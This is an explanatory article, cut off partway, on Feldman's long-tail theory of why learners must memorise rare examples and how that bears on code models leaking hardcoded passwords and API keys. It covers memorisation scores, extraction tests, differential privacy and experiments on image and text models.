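# Feldman's long-tail theory of memorisation and the prediction of which secrets a code model will leak

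## Secrets in code and what it means for a model to memorise one

In machine learning, a model memorises a training example when it keeps details specific to that example, as well as the patterns that many examples share. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that, under certain conditions, when data contain many rare kinds of example, a model must memorise individual examples to predict as accurately as possible. Classical learning theory instead treats memorisation as a fault to be limited so that the model does well on new data.

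Public code contains many passwords and access keys that programmers left in by mistake, and models trained on this code sometimes reproduce them. A theory about which examples a learner has to memorise might also predict which of these secrets will leak.

### Code models and their training

A code model is a language model trained on source code. Programmers use one to finish a line, write a function, or carry out whole tasks through products such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. In every case, the model reads text as tokens, each anything from a single character to a whole word, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

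Training applies this operation to existing text. At each position, the training software takes the probability the model gave to the actual next token and computes the negative logarithm of it as the loss. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a million gives about 13.8. The software then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss. If a file contains a password, the model is trained to predict its tokens like any others, and the loss on them stays high until the model gives them more probability.

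Developers usually pretrain a model on a huge and varied collection of text, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller, more specialised one. In *StarCoder*, Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) pretrained a model with 15.5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens from The Stack, a public collection of code from GitHub, then fine-tuned it on 35 billion tokens of Python. The arithmetic is the same in both stages, but if a company fine-tunes on a few thousand of its own files and runs through them ten times, each string in them gets a far larger share of the training than it would among a trillion tokens. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of fine-tuning on sensitive records, found that memorisation grew with longer training, smaller datasets and larger learning rates (the size of each update to the parameters).

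### Kinds of secret

Here, a secret is a string in code that gives access to something or identifies someone, and that its owner did not mean to publish. Secrets are made in very different ways, and how one is made largely determines whether a person or a model could guess it.

Issued keys are machine-generated by a service and have a fixed prefix followed by a random remainder. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Secret Leakage Risks in Code LLMs*, list some common formats: an Amazon Web Services (AWS) access key ID is "AKIA" followed by 16 capital letters or digits, and a Google API key is "AIza" followed by 35 characters. According to GitHub, its access tokens begin with a short code such as "ghp_" so that scanning software can spot a leaked one. After the code come 30 random characters and a six-character checksum, which a program can compute from the rest.

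Entropy, measured in bits, is the amount of uncertainty about a string before anyone has seen it; a string drawn evenly from N possibilities has log₂ N bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, so a coin toss has one bit and a random four-digit PIN a little over 13. By GitHub's calculation, thirty characters drawn from the 62 letters and digits come to 178 bits, which puts guessing out of the question. (Counting over tokens instead of characters gives a different picture, one that matters for how easily a model stores a key.)

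Passwords that people choose are less random, since people draw on words, dates and habit. The least random are default and sample credentials, such as "admin", "123456" or a placeholder where a key should go. These are very common and look like secrets to a search program, but they protect little or nothing. Yang, Velasco and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Risks in Code Models Through Training Dynamics*, collected possible passwords from Java files and used simple rules, including a list of common passwords, to discard 27,880 of them. A language model then judged the remaining 21,544, and only 9 per cent scored high enough to count as probably real. Without this kind of screening, any count of "leaked passwords" will consist mostly of strings that nobody needed to protect.

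Usernames, email addresses and IP addresses (the numbers that locate machines on a network) identify a person or a computer but don't necessarily give access to anything. Whether they are sensitive also depends on context. Li and colleagues paid 1,399 crowd workers to mark sensitive strings in 12,000 code files. The workers labelled 5,470 email addresses as confidential, 3,141 as author credits in licence headers and 1,407 as examples. They found only 598 passwords and 308 keys, even though the researchers had used detection tools to pick more than half of the files to find more of the rare types.

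### How secrets get into training data

Secrets usually get into public code when a programmer writes a key directly into a program to get it working and then publishes the program. In *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), the security company GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub contributions during 2025, 34 per cent more than the year before. Collections like The Stack contain public GitHub code copied in bulk, including the secrets in it.

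Secrets also enter training data through web pages. TechRadar's *Private API keys and passwords found in AI training dataset* reports that the firm Truffle Security scanned Common Crawl, an archive of the web that many developers train on, and found nearly 12,000 live secrets. People also paste keys into chatbots, and some of those conversations later become public datasets. In one such dataset, *WildCode Revisited* (2025) identified 84 conversations in which users had supplied a total of 34 different real keys.

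The largest survey of the problem is Truffle Security's scan of every public dataset on Hugging Face, the site where most openly available training data is kept. Dylan Ayrey published the results in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (June 2026). The scan covered 187 million files and found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, spread over 6,003 datasets. Among them were 8,557 keys to Google cloud accounts, 8,594 database logins and 349 GitHub access tokens. Many of the databases were plainly tutorials or side projects, with names like "test" and "myfirstdatabase", but one held more than 600 gigabytes. The scan also found a working AWS key belonging to a Brazilian lending company. Someone had pasted code containing the key into a chatbot, a public dataset captured the conversation, and about 18 copies followed.

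These figures describe what the datasets contain, not what any model has learned. Many datasets on Hugging Face are never used to train a code model. But the scan counted only credentials that still worked, and a model can memorise a cancelled key just as well as a live one.

Developers try to clean their data before training. Li and colleagues built a detector to find and mask sensitive strings, and it caught about 81 per cent of the keys in their test files. They also removed files that closely resembled one another, but if a key appears in two quite different files, both copies survive that step. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained on part of the cleaned dataset.

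### Trained with the secret and trained without it

Suppose a code model completes a line with someone's real password. It may have stored the password, or the password may have been "admin" and any competent model would have guessed it. To tell these apart one needs a comparison. Let p_in be the probability that a model produces the string correctly when its training data included it, and p_out the same probability for a model trained in the same way on the same data without it. Feldman defined the memorisation score as the difference:

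memorisation score = p_in − p_out

Training involves chance, so each probability is an average over possible runs. Feldman suggested treating an example as memorised when its score exceeds a fixed value such as 0.5. A score that high means that the learner fits the example well even though the rest of the data is little help in fitting it.

His definition concerned labels, such as the word "bird" attached to a photograph. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) extended it to text. It trains many models on random portions of a dataset, then compares the average performance on each text of the models that saw it with that of the models that did not. The same models can be used for every text, but *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) says the method requires hundreds or thousands of them and calls that impractical for large models.

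Ustaomeroglu and colleagues train only two models, one on each half of the data, and compare the logarithms of the probabilities that the models give to a string. This takes less computation, and it also reveals changes that barely affect the memorisation score. If training raises the probability of a key from one in 10⁵⁰ to one in 100,000, the memorisation score is still only 0.00001, yet the key has become 10⁴⁵ times more likely. An attacker who samples from the model 100,000 times would then get the key about once on average.

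*Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) also uses the term "memorization score", but for the share of a passage's tokens that a model reproduces correctly, without comparing that model to a second one.

### Extraction

An attacker cares about whether the model outputs the secret, and doesn't have or need a model trained without it. The standard test, as defined in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, prompts the model with the text that came just before the secret in training and checks whether greedy decoding produces the secret. If the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789", and the model continues "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable.

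Other versions of the test change the prompt, the way of picking tokens or the rule for counting a success, and these changes can alter the result. Yang and colleagues prompted their models with code from both sides of a secret, but removed 50 neighbouring tokens along with the secret. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) tests the same strings with and without extra surrounding text, and finds that the extra text can lead a model to produce a string or prevent it from doing so. A failed extraction therefore shows only that one prompt did not work. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) makes the more general point that a model can encode a sequence that no prompt reliably gets it to output.

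Extraction and the memorisation score can disagree in both directions. A default password is easy to extract but has a score near zero, because p_out is almost as high as p_in. A random key that appears in fifty files can also be easy to extract and have a score near zero, because a model trained without one of those files still learns the key from the other forty-nine, so p_out stays close to p_in. Every copy has to be removed to test whether the model could have produced the key without ever seeing it.

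The opposite case, a high score with no extraction, is more restricted. If a model gives an entire string a probability above one half after some prompt, each token must also have a probability above one half at its turn, so greedy decoding from that prompt will produce the string. Extraction must then fail for another reason, perhaps because the attacker does not have the original prompt. A score can also be high because it averages accuracy over tokens. A model that gives each of 25 tokens a probability of 0.9 has an average accuracy of 90 per cent, but sampling from it will produce the whole string only about 7 per cent of the time.

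### Two ways for a secret to be hard

Researchers often use "hard to learn" to mean two different things about a secret. A secret is hard to derive when a model that never saw it cannot predict it, so p_out is near zero. It is hard to fit when the model gives it a low probability (p_in) even while training on it.

A random key is always hard to derive. A model can learn the prefix of a GitHub token from other tokens, but no amount of other code helps it predict the thirty random characters. Whether the key is also hard to fit depends on other factors, including how often it appears and how long training lasts. A default password is neither hard to derive nor hard to fit. An email address that follows a pattern falls between these cases. If a project lists ten colleagues' addresses in the form first.last@company.com, a model can make a fair guess at the eleventh from the person's name. The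 guess may be right, and may do harm, even if the model has not memorised that address.

Some invented numbers make the differences plain, taking p_out from a model that saw no copy of the string:

| String | p_out | p_in | Memorisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random key, well fitted | about 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Random key, poorly fitted | about 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Default password | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
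| Email address that follows a pattern | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The score cannot exceed either p_in or 1 − p_out, so a high score requires a string that is hard to derive but that the model has fitted. The first two rows have the same p_out but differ entirely in what the model would leak.

The two meanings of "hard" have opposite implications for memorisation. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues vary how hard a secret is to work out from the rest of the record, and a model that cannot work it out can lower its loss on the secret only by storing it. Yang and colleagues call a secret hard to learn if its average probability stayed low over ten rounds of training, which means the model had mostly failed to store it.

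## Feldman's argument that learning from rare examples requires memorising them

Neural networks that classify images or text often label 95 to 100 per cent of their training examples correctly, but only 50 to 80 per cent of new ones. A gap this wide means they must have fitted many labels they could not have predicted, including some that are wrong. Before 2019, several theorists had shown that this kind of fitting can be harmless. But in the problems they analysed, other algorithms did just as well without fitting the odd examples, so these results don't explain why the most accurate systems fit nearly all their training examples.

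Feldman's 2020 paper at STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, gives a reason why learning algorithms may have to memorise some training examples. Many kinds of example are so rare that a dataset contains only one of each. Some of these examples are worth memorising because more of their kind will turn up later. Others are one-off oddities, and the data doesn't show which are which. To get the full benefit of the useful examples, an algorithm therefore has to memorise the useless ones too.

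### The learning problem

The basic model has N items, each with one correct label and none resembling any other. The learner receives n training examples, each a random item with its label, and common items come up more often. It produces a rule that labels all N items. The rule's error is the probability that it mislabels a new random item, so mislabelling an item that makes up 1 per cent of the data adds 1 percentage point.

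The learner starts without knowing the labels or the frequencies. The labels come from a probability distribution over possible labellings, which may contain strong patterns or none. To set the frequencies, Feldman starts with a list of N possible values, called the prior. He independently gives each item a random value from the list, then rescales the values so that they sum to one. Someone with the list might know that one item in a hundred is common, but not which ones. Feldman also assumes that an item's label carries no information about its frequency.

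The theorem concerns the error averaged over the random frequencies, labelling and training examples, and over any random steps in the learner. Its benchmark, written opt, is the lowest average error any algorithm could achieve. Classical results often compare a learner with a perfect predictor instead, which here would have an error of zero. That is a poor comparison when many future items never appeared in training, because if the labels have no pattern, every learner has to guess the labels of those items.

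### The cost of an unfitted example

A singleton is an item that appears exactly once in the training data. In its simplest form, the theorem is

average error ≥ opt + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons that the learner mislabels)

where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

Here α is the frequency of an item, and E is an average over the frequencies that an item can have under the prior. By Bayes' rule, τ₁ is the expected frequency of an item given that it appeared exactly once in n draws. An item of frequency α appears exactly once with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, because it can appear in any of the n positions and must be absent from the other n − 1. If we average the possible frequencies, weighting each by this probability, the factor n cancels and we get τ₁.

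The proof is fairly short. Mislabelling an item adds its frequency to the error. The learner can estimate that frequency only from the number of times the item appears in the training data, and for an item that appears once, the expected frequency is τ₁. The labels can't improve this estimate, because the model makes them independent of the frequencies. The other items can't improve it either, because they don't resemble this one and each item's frequency was drawn separately. For items that appear two or three times, the expected frequencies are τ₂ and τ₃, and the full theorem adds up the expected error from mislabelling items at each count.

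The optimal algorithm repeats every label in the training data and picks the most probable label for items that never appeared there. It doesn't need the list of frequencies to do this.

### A small example

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, drawn from two sorts of item. There are 500 "atypical" items, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, and 50,000 "outliers", each with a frequency of 1 in 100,000, so each sort makes up half of the data. The labels follow no pattern, and there are so many possible labels that a guess is almost always wrong.

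| | Atypical items | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 500 | 50,000 |
| Frequency of each | 1/1,000 | 1/100,000 |
| Expected singletons | 184 | 495 |
| Error added if the learner mislabels all of these | 18.4 points | 0.5 points |

The 679 singletons together carry about 0.189 of the total frequency. Dividing that by 679 gives a τ₁ of about 0.00028, or 0.28/n. A learner that ignores every singleton therefore has an error about 19 percentage points above the optimum. The optimum itself has an error of about 68 per cent, because roughly that share of future draws will be items that never appeared in training.

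Nearly all of the loss comes from the 184 atypical items. If the learner could pick them out, it could avoid memorising the 495 outliers and lose only half a point. But each of the 679 items has appeared once, the learner can't tell an item's frequency from its label, and each item has the same 27 per cent chance of being atypical. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020), which builds on the same model, also points out that a learner could safely ignore the lightest subpopulations if it could identify them.

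Standard bounds on a learner's error are a poor guide to how much to memorise. They have to hold for every possible set of frequencies, including one in which all the singletons are outliers and memorising them brings almost no benefit. A designer who relied on such a bound would fit none of the singletons and lose the 19 points.

Feldman's model assumes that the learner has unlimited storage and that fitting a worthless label doesn't affect predictions for other items. If storage were limited, or if fitting an outlier made those predictions worse, the best policy might be to fit only some of the singletons, and the theorem can't be used to choose which ones.

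### How much of the data must be rare

Feldman's numerical example uses a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow this law. With 50,000 items and 50,000 training examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17 per cent of the examples are singletons. Multiplying τ₁ by the number of singletons gives about 8 percentage points of error for a learner that gets every singleton wrong. With ten equally likely labels, a random guess is right one time in ten, so a learner that guesses the labels of singletons at random adds about 7 points to the optimal error of about 15 per cent. With two labels, it adds 4 points to an optimal error of 8.5 per cent.

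The rarest item in this example has a frequency of 0.09/n. A singleton has an average frequency about five times as high, because it might be a fairly common item that happened to come up only once.

Whether memorisation is necessary depends on how much of the data consists of items with frequencies near 1/n, which a dataset of size n will contain about once each. Feldman proves that τ₁ is at least 1/(5n) times the share of the data made up of items with frequencies between 1/(3n) and 2/n. Conversely, he proves that if there is a wide enough gap in the frequencies around 1/n, ignoring singletons adds negligible error, however many there are, so rarity alone doesn't make memorisation necessary.

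The small example shows this if we replace the 500 atypical items with 50 items that each have a frequency of 1 in 100. Almost all of these appear several times. The 495 outliers still appear once each, so singletons still make up about half of the dataset, but ignoring them all now lowers accuracy by only about half a point instead of 19. A long tail in Feldman's sense therefore has to include rare kinds that are likely to recur, as well as kinds that almost never do.

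### Wrong labels

The theorem so far assumes that every label is correct. Feldman extends it to mislabelled data by assuming that a singleton's label in the dataset is still more likely to be right than any other label. The margin is the probability that this label is right minus the probability of the next most likely one. Not fitting the singleton then raises the expected error by τ₁ times this margin.

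If, for instance, an error process replaces 20 per cent of labels with random ones, and the true labels follow no pattern, the margin is 0.8. Fitting is still the best policy for every singleton, including the mislabelled ones, because the learner can't distinguish them from the rest.

Memorising a wrong label can make the model worse when the example has many others like it. If one photograph of a sparrow is labelled "fish" and 200 similar ones are labelled "bird", the mistake can be detected from the other photographs. The argument for memorising wrong labels therefore covers only rare examples. Feldman adds that the usual benchmark datasets have few wrong labels, and that these are mostly on such atypical examples.

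### From isolated items to groups of similar ones

Real data rarely repeat an item exactly. Two photographs of sparrows differ in nearly every pixel, so a particular training photograph has practically no chance of appearing again in new data. If a model's answers on its training photographs had no connection to its answers on other photographs, fitting the training photographs would not improve its accuracy on new data.

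Feldman therefore replaces each item with a subpopulation, a group of similar examples that share a label, such as sparrows in flight against a cloudy sky. His argument also requires coupling, which means that the model's prediction on a training example is close to its prediction on a random new member of the same subpopulation. A number λ₁, from 0 for no coupling to 1 for perfect coupling, measures how close the two predictions are when the training data contain only one member. Each unfitted singleton then adds λ₁τ₁ to the expected error, so the original theorem applies unchanged when coupling is perfect, and the argument fails when there is none.

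Coupling is easy to establish for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new example the label of the most similar training example. If all the members of a subpopulation are closer to one another than to anything outside it, a single training example determines the prediction for all of them, so λ₁ is 1. Feldman also proves that coupling holds for a class of linear classifiers when different subpopulations point in nearly unrelated directions. In his illustration, the number of dimensions required grows roughly as n², so 50,000 examples would need billions, though fewer may be enough in practice.

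Feldman does not prove coupling for deep neural networks. He argues that their last layer behaves somewhat like both of these simpler methods, so they probably show coupling as well. That is plausible, but the theorem then applies to the systems people actually use only under an assumption about how they behave. The subpopulations are also hard to observe. They depend on how the learner represents the data and need not match any category that a person would name, so nobody can simply count how many have a frequency near 1/n. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) reports experiments on image datasets to find training examples whose removal harms predictions on similar test examples.

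### From fitting to memorising

The theorem is about fitting, and a learner can fit a singleton without memorising it if it can predict the label from the rest of the data. Feldman connects fitting to memorisation through the memorisation score, p_in − p_out. If a learner would get an example wrong 90 per cent of the time without having seen it, it can reduce that error to zero only with a score of 0.9. The conclusion that memorisation is necessary therefore also assumes that the labels of many singletons are hard to predict from the other examples. The labels may follow no pattern, or they may follow one that no practical algorithm can find, such as the output of a cryptographic function.

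The average memorisation score over a whole dataset is almost exactly equal to the generalisation gap, which is the error on new data minus the error on training data. This is because the average of p_in is the accuracy on the training data, and the average of p_out is the test accuracy with one fewer training example. For instance, a network that gets 100 per cent of its training examples right and 70 per cent of new ones has an average score of about 0.30.

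This explains how researchers could have been measuring memorisation for decades under another name. But *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, points out that researchers cannot tell from the gap which examples a model has memorised. An average of 0.30 could mean that the network fully memorised 30 per cent of its examples and none of the rest, or that every example has a score of 0.30.

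### What privacy costs rare groups

If accuracy requires memorisation, any method that limits memorisation should reduce accuracy, and the loss should fall mainly on rare examples. The clearest case is differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that no single training example has much influence on the result. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one entry and any set of possible outcomes,

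probability with one dataset ≤ e^ε × (probability with the other) + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing one entry can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 10.5 per cent.

Feldman shows that a weaker version of this condition is enough to limit memorisation. The weaker version covers only how changing one label affects one prediction. If an example's label is unpredictable, the probability that a private model gets it right is at most e^ε times the probability that the best guess is right, plus δ. With ten equally likely labels, ε = 1 and a negligible δ, this limit is 27 per cent, even though the correct label was in the training data. The theorem then gives the loss of accuracy that results from getting singletons wrong.

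The size of this loss depends on how well the data cover each group. Feldman considers two groups that each have 5,000 subpopulations with Zipf frequencies and ten possible labels. One group supplies 50,000 training examples and the other 10,000. Capping every memorisation score at 0.5, which adds the same error here as differential privacy with ε of about 1.8, adds at least 1.5 points of error for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller one. A group with as many training examples as the larger one but five times as many subpopulations loses 3.1 points. He suggests designers could balance these losses by setting different levels of privacy for different groups, if the greater accuracy justifies the extra risk to people in the less protected group.

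The gap can be much larger in extreme cases. *How unfair is private learning?* (Sanyal, Hu and Yang, 2022) studies private algorithms that make no mistakes on subpopulations with more than one training example. It proves that, for ε below 1.11 and δ below 0.01, there are long-tailed datasets on which such an algorithm has an overall error below 2.5 per cent but an error at least 50 percentage points higher on the rare subpopulations. Those subpopulations can therefore make up no more than 5 per cent of the data, so their high error has little effect on the overall error. The proof does not establish how common such datasets are.

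Neither result depends on how the algorithm achieves privacy. The usual method for neural networks, DP-SGD, caps each example's influence on each parameter update and adds random noise. In *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026), Zhang, Xie and colleagues analyse this process mathematically in a two-layer network and find that the cap and the noise both weaken the network's memory of details that would have helped it classify atypical examples. Other limits on memorisation can have a similar effect. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a penalty that suppressed memorisation lowered accuracy on image classes with few training examples and had mixed effects on larger classes.

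### Later theory and objections

Feldman's theorem gives a lower bound on what a learner loses by not fitting, but it doesn't guarantee that a learner that does fit will do well. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) provides both the bound and the guarantee in a simple geometric setting. Its motivating example is film reviews, where a few negative reviews are full of praise until the verdict. In its model, positive examples form one cluster, most negative examples form a second, and the remaining negative examples form a third on the far side of the positives.

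A linear classifier draws a single straight boundary, so it always misclassifies the third cluster. If that cluster contains 10 per cent of the negative examples, the error stays near 5 per cent however far apart the clusters are. A classifier that fits a separate cluster to the minority can bring its error close to zero. This supports the idea that models need enough capacity for rare groups, which is a weaker claim than Feldman's. The minority cluster has a fixed share of the data, so a large dataset contains many examples of it, and removing any one would hardly matter.

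Feldman's model also does not describe how a network learns. Earlier analyses of two-layer networks had concluded that memorising details specific to an example, which they treated as noise, was harmful beyond a certain point. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, trace this conclusion to the assumption that the noise is alike in every class. When each class has its own characteristic variation, the details a network memorises from one example can help it recognise other atypical members of the same class. Memorisation is still harmful if those details have little in common within the class and the main signal is also weak. Their result also implies that adding data to one class can reduce accuracy on atypical examples of another.

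Fitting a singleton may also improve predictions outside its own subpopulation. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) consider examples made up of several features, where the quantity to predict is a weighted sum of the features present. They prove that a learner that fits its training data can recover the weights of many features that appeared only once, and can then predict correctly on new combinations of them. If the training values contain random errors with variance σ², the expected squared error on a combination of t such features is at most about σ²t. The result relies on the features' contributions adding up, so the learner does not have to learn how to combine them.

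*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) poses a more serious challenge. Suppose most training photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand. A network can learn to classify most of them by background, which is easy, and memorise the few cows on sand by their incidental details. Its training error is then zero, so nothing pushes it to learn what a cow looks like, and it fails when cows and camels appear equally often on both backgrounds. The paper proves that this happens in a linear model. If the examples have no incidental details to memorise, the same training procedure produces a model that relies on the animal.

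This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Feldman assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Bayat and colleagues also accept that memorisation can be beneficial or even essential in other cases. In their example, the cows on sand have high memorisation scores because the network has learned the wrong pattern, even though a better learner could have predicted their labels from the other cows. A high score therefore shows that this network needed the example, but does not by itself show that every accurate learner would.

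Feldman's 2019 theorem is about memorising labels, and a model could in principle remember that an unusual photograph shows a bird while keeping very little of the photograph. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) study how much of the training data itself a learner must retain. They measure "excess memorisation", the number of bits that the model holds about its training examples beyond what it holds about the distribution they came from.

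In one of their problems, a learner must decide whether a new point belongs to a cluster or to the general background, given a few examples from the cluster. If each example consists of d numbers and the learner has k examples, any reasonably accurate learner must retain on the order of d/k bits of excess information. Ignoring constant factors, if d is 10,000, the learner must retain about 10,000 bits with one example and about 1,000 with ten. For this problem, a learner can memorise less without losing accuracy only if it has more examples from the same cluster. In another of their problems, the requirement falls much faster as k grows, in proportion to d/2²ᵏ, so five examples reduce it to about ten bits for the same d.

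Feldman and colleagues connect these problems to language models by treating next-token prediction as classification, where the preceding text is the example and the next token is its label. Texts with similar meanings form clusters in the model's internal representation, and many of those clusters have only a few members in the training data. The connection is informal because the proofs cover idealised clusters, not text.

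## Tests of the theory on images and on text

Feldman's theorem describes an idealised learner, so only experiments can show whether real networks behave the same way. If they do, the examples they memorise should be unusual, and removing those examples should reduce accuracy more than removing others. Each memorised example should also help mainly with the few new examples that resemble it. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested these predictions on images in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, and other researchers later adapted the tests to text.

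### Measuring memorisation across a whole dataset

Training is partly random, so measuring one image's memorisation score to within about 0.1 takes on the order of 100 training runs. Measuring the scores of all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100 would take about 5 million runs. Each run took about four hours, so the total would be about 20 million hours of computing.

Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70 per cent of the data. Any given image is missing from the training data of about 30 per cent of the networks, so the same networks can be used to score every image. With 4,000 networks, about 2,800 were trained on a particular photograph and 1,200 were not. If 95 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second label the photograph correctly, the photograph's score is 0.65. Its influence on a test image is calculated in the same way, as the share of the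 first group that labels the test image correctly minus the share of the second group that does.

Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and another 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained 2,000 on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They prove that the typical error of a score is at most about 0.035 with 4,000 networks and 0.05 with 2,000.

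This estimate differs slightly from Feldman's original score because the comparison networks are also trained without 30 per cent of the other images. Suppose a dataset contains two nearly identical photographs, either of which is enough to teach a network the label. The first photograph's original score is zero, because removing it from the full dataset still leaves the second. But 30 per cent of the networks trained without the first photograph are also trained without the second, so the estimate is 0.3.

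### What memorised images contribute

On ImageNet, about 32 per cent of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Images with scores near zero looked typical of their class, while images with scores near one were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. Removing the 32 per cent lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. Networks trained on MNIST memorised much less, as one would expect from a dataset with thousands of similar examples of each digit.

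A difference of 0.8 points is small, but the theory doesn't require a large one, since the memorised images include outliers and mislabelled examples that don't help the network classify anything else. A simpler explanation of the result is that a network may learn more from an unusual image than from another typical one, whether or not the unusual image belongs to a rare group that will appear again.

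In a more specific test, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class. The training image had to have a memorisation score of at least 0.25, and including it in training had to raise the chance of a correct label on the test image by at least 0.15.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in those pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
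| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one such helper | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Nearly nine in ten of the affected CIFAR-100 and ImageNet test images depended on a single training image, as expected if that image was the only one from its subpopulation in the training data. The researchers then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the helpful training images, which made up at most 2 per cent of the training set. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1 to 73.5 per cent. Almost all of that loss came from the 888 affected test images, on which accuracy fell from 72 to 45 per cent. Memorising the helpful images therefore brought little benefit beyond the few test images that each one resembled.

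Some of that benefit comes from how people assembled the datasets. Image pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs, and CIFAR-100 has many near-duplicates. But more than 80 per cent of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs looked alike without coming from the same series.

The method also worked when Zhou and colleagues applied it in 2025 to 100 networks that predict the sum of several digits, using data in which the digit 9 was rare. Each of the ten most memorised examples containing a 9 appeared exactly once in the training set.

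### Suppressing memorisation without removing data

Removing an image takes away everything a network could have learned from it, but the theorem is about a learner that has the image and fails to fit its label. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* comes closer to that situation. It gives every training image an arbitrary extra label and trains an added output of the network to predict it. The output can do this only if the network keeps details that distinguish one image from another. On ImageNet, with 100,000 possible extra labels, it predicted the correct one for about 70 per cent of the images. A penalty then discourages the network from keeping such details.

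The penalty raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points, to 68.5 per cent, but lowered it on CIFAR-100 and did not improve it on small portions of ImageNet. This fits the theory fairly well, because a larger dataset has more examples of each kind and fewer kinds with only one example.

The penalty that produced the gain on the full ImageNet dataset acted only on the last of the network's 12 layers, and details of individual images became easier to recover from layers 2 to 6. When the penalty covered every layer, the gain disappeared, so it may not mean that networks would do better to memorise less. The extra labels also measure something different from Feldman's score. A network may keep enough detail to recognise a typical photograph of a dog even though it would have labelled that photograph correctly without training on it.

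*Captured by Captions* (2025) reports that CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, memorised both atypical examples and examples with wrong or imprecise captions. Most of this memorisation was in the part of the model that processes text, and reducing it there improved performance on later tasks. This doesn't contradict Feldman's argument, which gives no reason to memorise a bad caption on a common sort of picture.

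### Texts with a single label

The terms of the theory change their meaning from one text task to another:

| Task | Example | Label | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | A photograph | Its class | Accuracy on new photographs |
| Text classification and inference | A short text or a pair of sentences | Its class | Accuracy on new texts |
| Language modelling | A document | Each next token in it | Share of tokens predicted correctly in new documents |
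| Translation | A sentence with its translation | The whole translation | Quality and probability of new translations |

Text classification is the text task closest to image classification. Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, used three datasets: 6,920 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, 10,000 questions and answers sorted into ten topics, and 10,000 sentence pairs for inference, where the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second.

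They avoided retraining thousands of models by using an influence function, which estimates how the probability of the correct label would change if training gave an example slightly less weight. Their score is equivalent to

score = p × gᵀH⁻¹g

where p is the probability that the trained model gives to the correct label. The vector g is the gradient of the example's loss, which gives the direction and strength of its pull on the parameters. The matrix H describes how steeply the average loss over the whole dataset curves as the parameters move. An easy example has a score near zero because g is tiny. An example that the model has failed to fit also has a score near zero, because p is tiny. The scores aren't differences between probabilities, and the highest ones were above 10, so they can rank examples but can't be set against a threshold such as 0.25.

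In the most memorised tenth of the negative film reviews, 36 per cent of phrases were positive, compared with 23 per cent in all negative reviews and 15 per cent in the least memorised tenth. Many of the most memorised reviews praised a film before condemning it. In the inference data, one highly ranked pair required the model to connect "keyboard" with "piano", two words that were paired only twice in the training set.

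Removing the most memorised 30 per cent of the film reviews lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, against 0.70 for a random 30 per cent. Removing the most memorised examples also did more harm than random removal on the other two datasets. Models that classify text therefore also memorise unusual examples, and those examples contribute more to accuracy than the average example does. However, Zheng and Jiang did not look for pairs of training and test sentences, so their results don't show that the benefit comes from rare groups. They also started from a model already trained on a great deal of other text, and a phrase that is rare in 10,000 examples may not have been rare in that text.

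### Whole documents

Every token in a document serves as a label for a language model, so *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* scores a document by the share of its tokens that a model predicts correctly. The paper uses about 2.1 million documents from each of three collections: news articles, web pages and Wikipedia articles. For each collection, it trains 400 models, each for 60 passes over a random quarter of the documents.

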